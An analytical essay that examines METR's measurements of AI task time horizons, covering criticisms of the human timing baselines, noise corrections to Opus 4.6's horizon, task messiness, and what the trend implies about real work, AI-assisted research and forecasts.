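In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to how METR measured human completion times. METR used 286 successful timings for its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, about three per task by his estimate. It recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour. Witkin argues that a few acquaintances of one organisation cannot represent software engineers in general, and that paying by the hour rewards slow work.

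The pay scheme encourages slow work less than hourly pay alone would. People who succeeded also received half their hourly rate for the average time others had taken, and the fastest person received a further bonus of their full rate for that time. Someone on $100 an hour, working on a task that took others four hours on average, would earn $900 for succeeding first in three hours and $700 for succeeding in five without being the fastest. Anyone who does not expect to be the fastest still has an incentive to work slowly.

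Small samples make individual task lengths very noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging three attempts reduces the factor for attempts to about 1.8. The measured length also depends heavily on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues timed fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers.

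If all of this affects tasks of all lengths equally, it doesn't change the doubling time. Witkin's objection is therefore a strong reason not to take "12 hours" literally, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend.

Because METR's estimates of task length contain random noise, the tasks recorded as longest are more likely than others to have been overestimated, and only the strongest models' horizons depend on those tasks. To estimate the horizons without this noise, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction made little difference to models before Opus 4.5 but lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on the exact figure, since a similar amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

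If the correction is about right, Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon falls from well above the four-month trend's prediction of 7.1 hours to almost exactly that. Also limiting the estimate to private tasks lowers it to 5 hours 20 minutes. This is still slightly closer to 7.1 hours than to the seven-month trend's 3.1 hours, but the likelihood ratio in favor of the four-month trend is only 1.3. Opus 4.6 can therefore be strong evidence for the faster trend or almost none, depending on choices that METR considers reasonable. This makes results from later models more important, although the lengths of their tasks are even harder to check.

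#### Artificial tasks

Witkin also argues that METR's headline result should have been the models' low success rate on messier tasks, since METR regards messiness as typical of real work. METR rated its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

He is right about the level of performance, but Kwa and colleagues found that success rates on the messier and tidier halves rose at a similar pace, with no sign of a plateau in the messier half. This supports using the suite to measure the rate of improvement. The support is limited because even the messier half consists of tasks that a computer can score, and the comparison ended with the models of early 2025.

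METR's January note is in some ways harsher on METR's work than METR's critics are. It argues that developers can train on any task a computer can score, so a test will overstate real performance unless it is more realistic than the developers' own training material, which is hard for a small organisation to achieve. The note still supports the long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months and says the paper estimated it well. It also puts growth over the nine months since the paper at about sixfold, or one doubling every 3.5 months. The two rates are compatible only if the long-run slope describes 2019 to 2025 as a whole and not the pace at the end of that period.

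### The suite, real work, causes and the future

A match between later models and the four-month trend is evidence only of how fast horizons grew on self-contained software tasks that a computer can score. People often also draw conclusions from it about real work, why the pace increased and whether it will continue, but each of these needs separate evidence.

The suite's trend carries over to real work only if horizons on real work stay a constant fraction of horizons on the suite. If the suite's horizon doubles every four months and the real one every six, the ratio between them doubles every year. The gap could plausibly widen because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes in its summary of METR's November results. The best direct evidence comes from research inside OpenAI, but OpenAI's figures are compatible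 with either rate.

A longer horizon also may not save a proportionate amount of labour. METR argues in its January note that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that fails half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix. Estimating a speed-up from horizons would require records of how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work.

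It is even harder to tell from a trend line why the pace increased, because more reinforcement learning, AI help with research and one developer catching up with another would all lengthen horizons. METR investigated the causes directly at Anthropic. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The most dramatic evidence was an informal poll in which employees estimated that they were up to 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR considered this evidence very weak, because employees put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

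Interviews at OpenAI also suggest a limited role for AI in 2026. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, although models helped to carry them out. Some pre-training researchers had developed ideas with an AI agent. AI can speed up research by doing the routine parts, so these answers are consistent with METR's finding, but they are not independent evidence for its size.

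The task horizons measured so far fit two explanations of the speed-up, which have different implications for how long the pace can last. If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, growth should eventually slow, but if AI assistance caused it, each stronger model should make the next one arrive sooner.

Past exponential growth is weak evidence about when that growth will end, because a logistic curve also rises exponentially before it levels off. METR does not fit a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without a slowdown tiny differences in the data would produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. Kwa and colleagues also left future changes in the trend out of their forecast intervals, though they attributed most of their uncertainty to those changes and to the difference between their tasks and real ones.

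In its Anthropic investigation, METR found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This offers some evidence about the near future without extrapolating a trend. Infobae reports, however, that METR has no confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Beyond a year, forecasts depend mainly on assumptions. According to METR's January note, changing only how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes in the AI Futures Project's model can move the forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.
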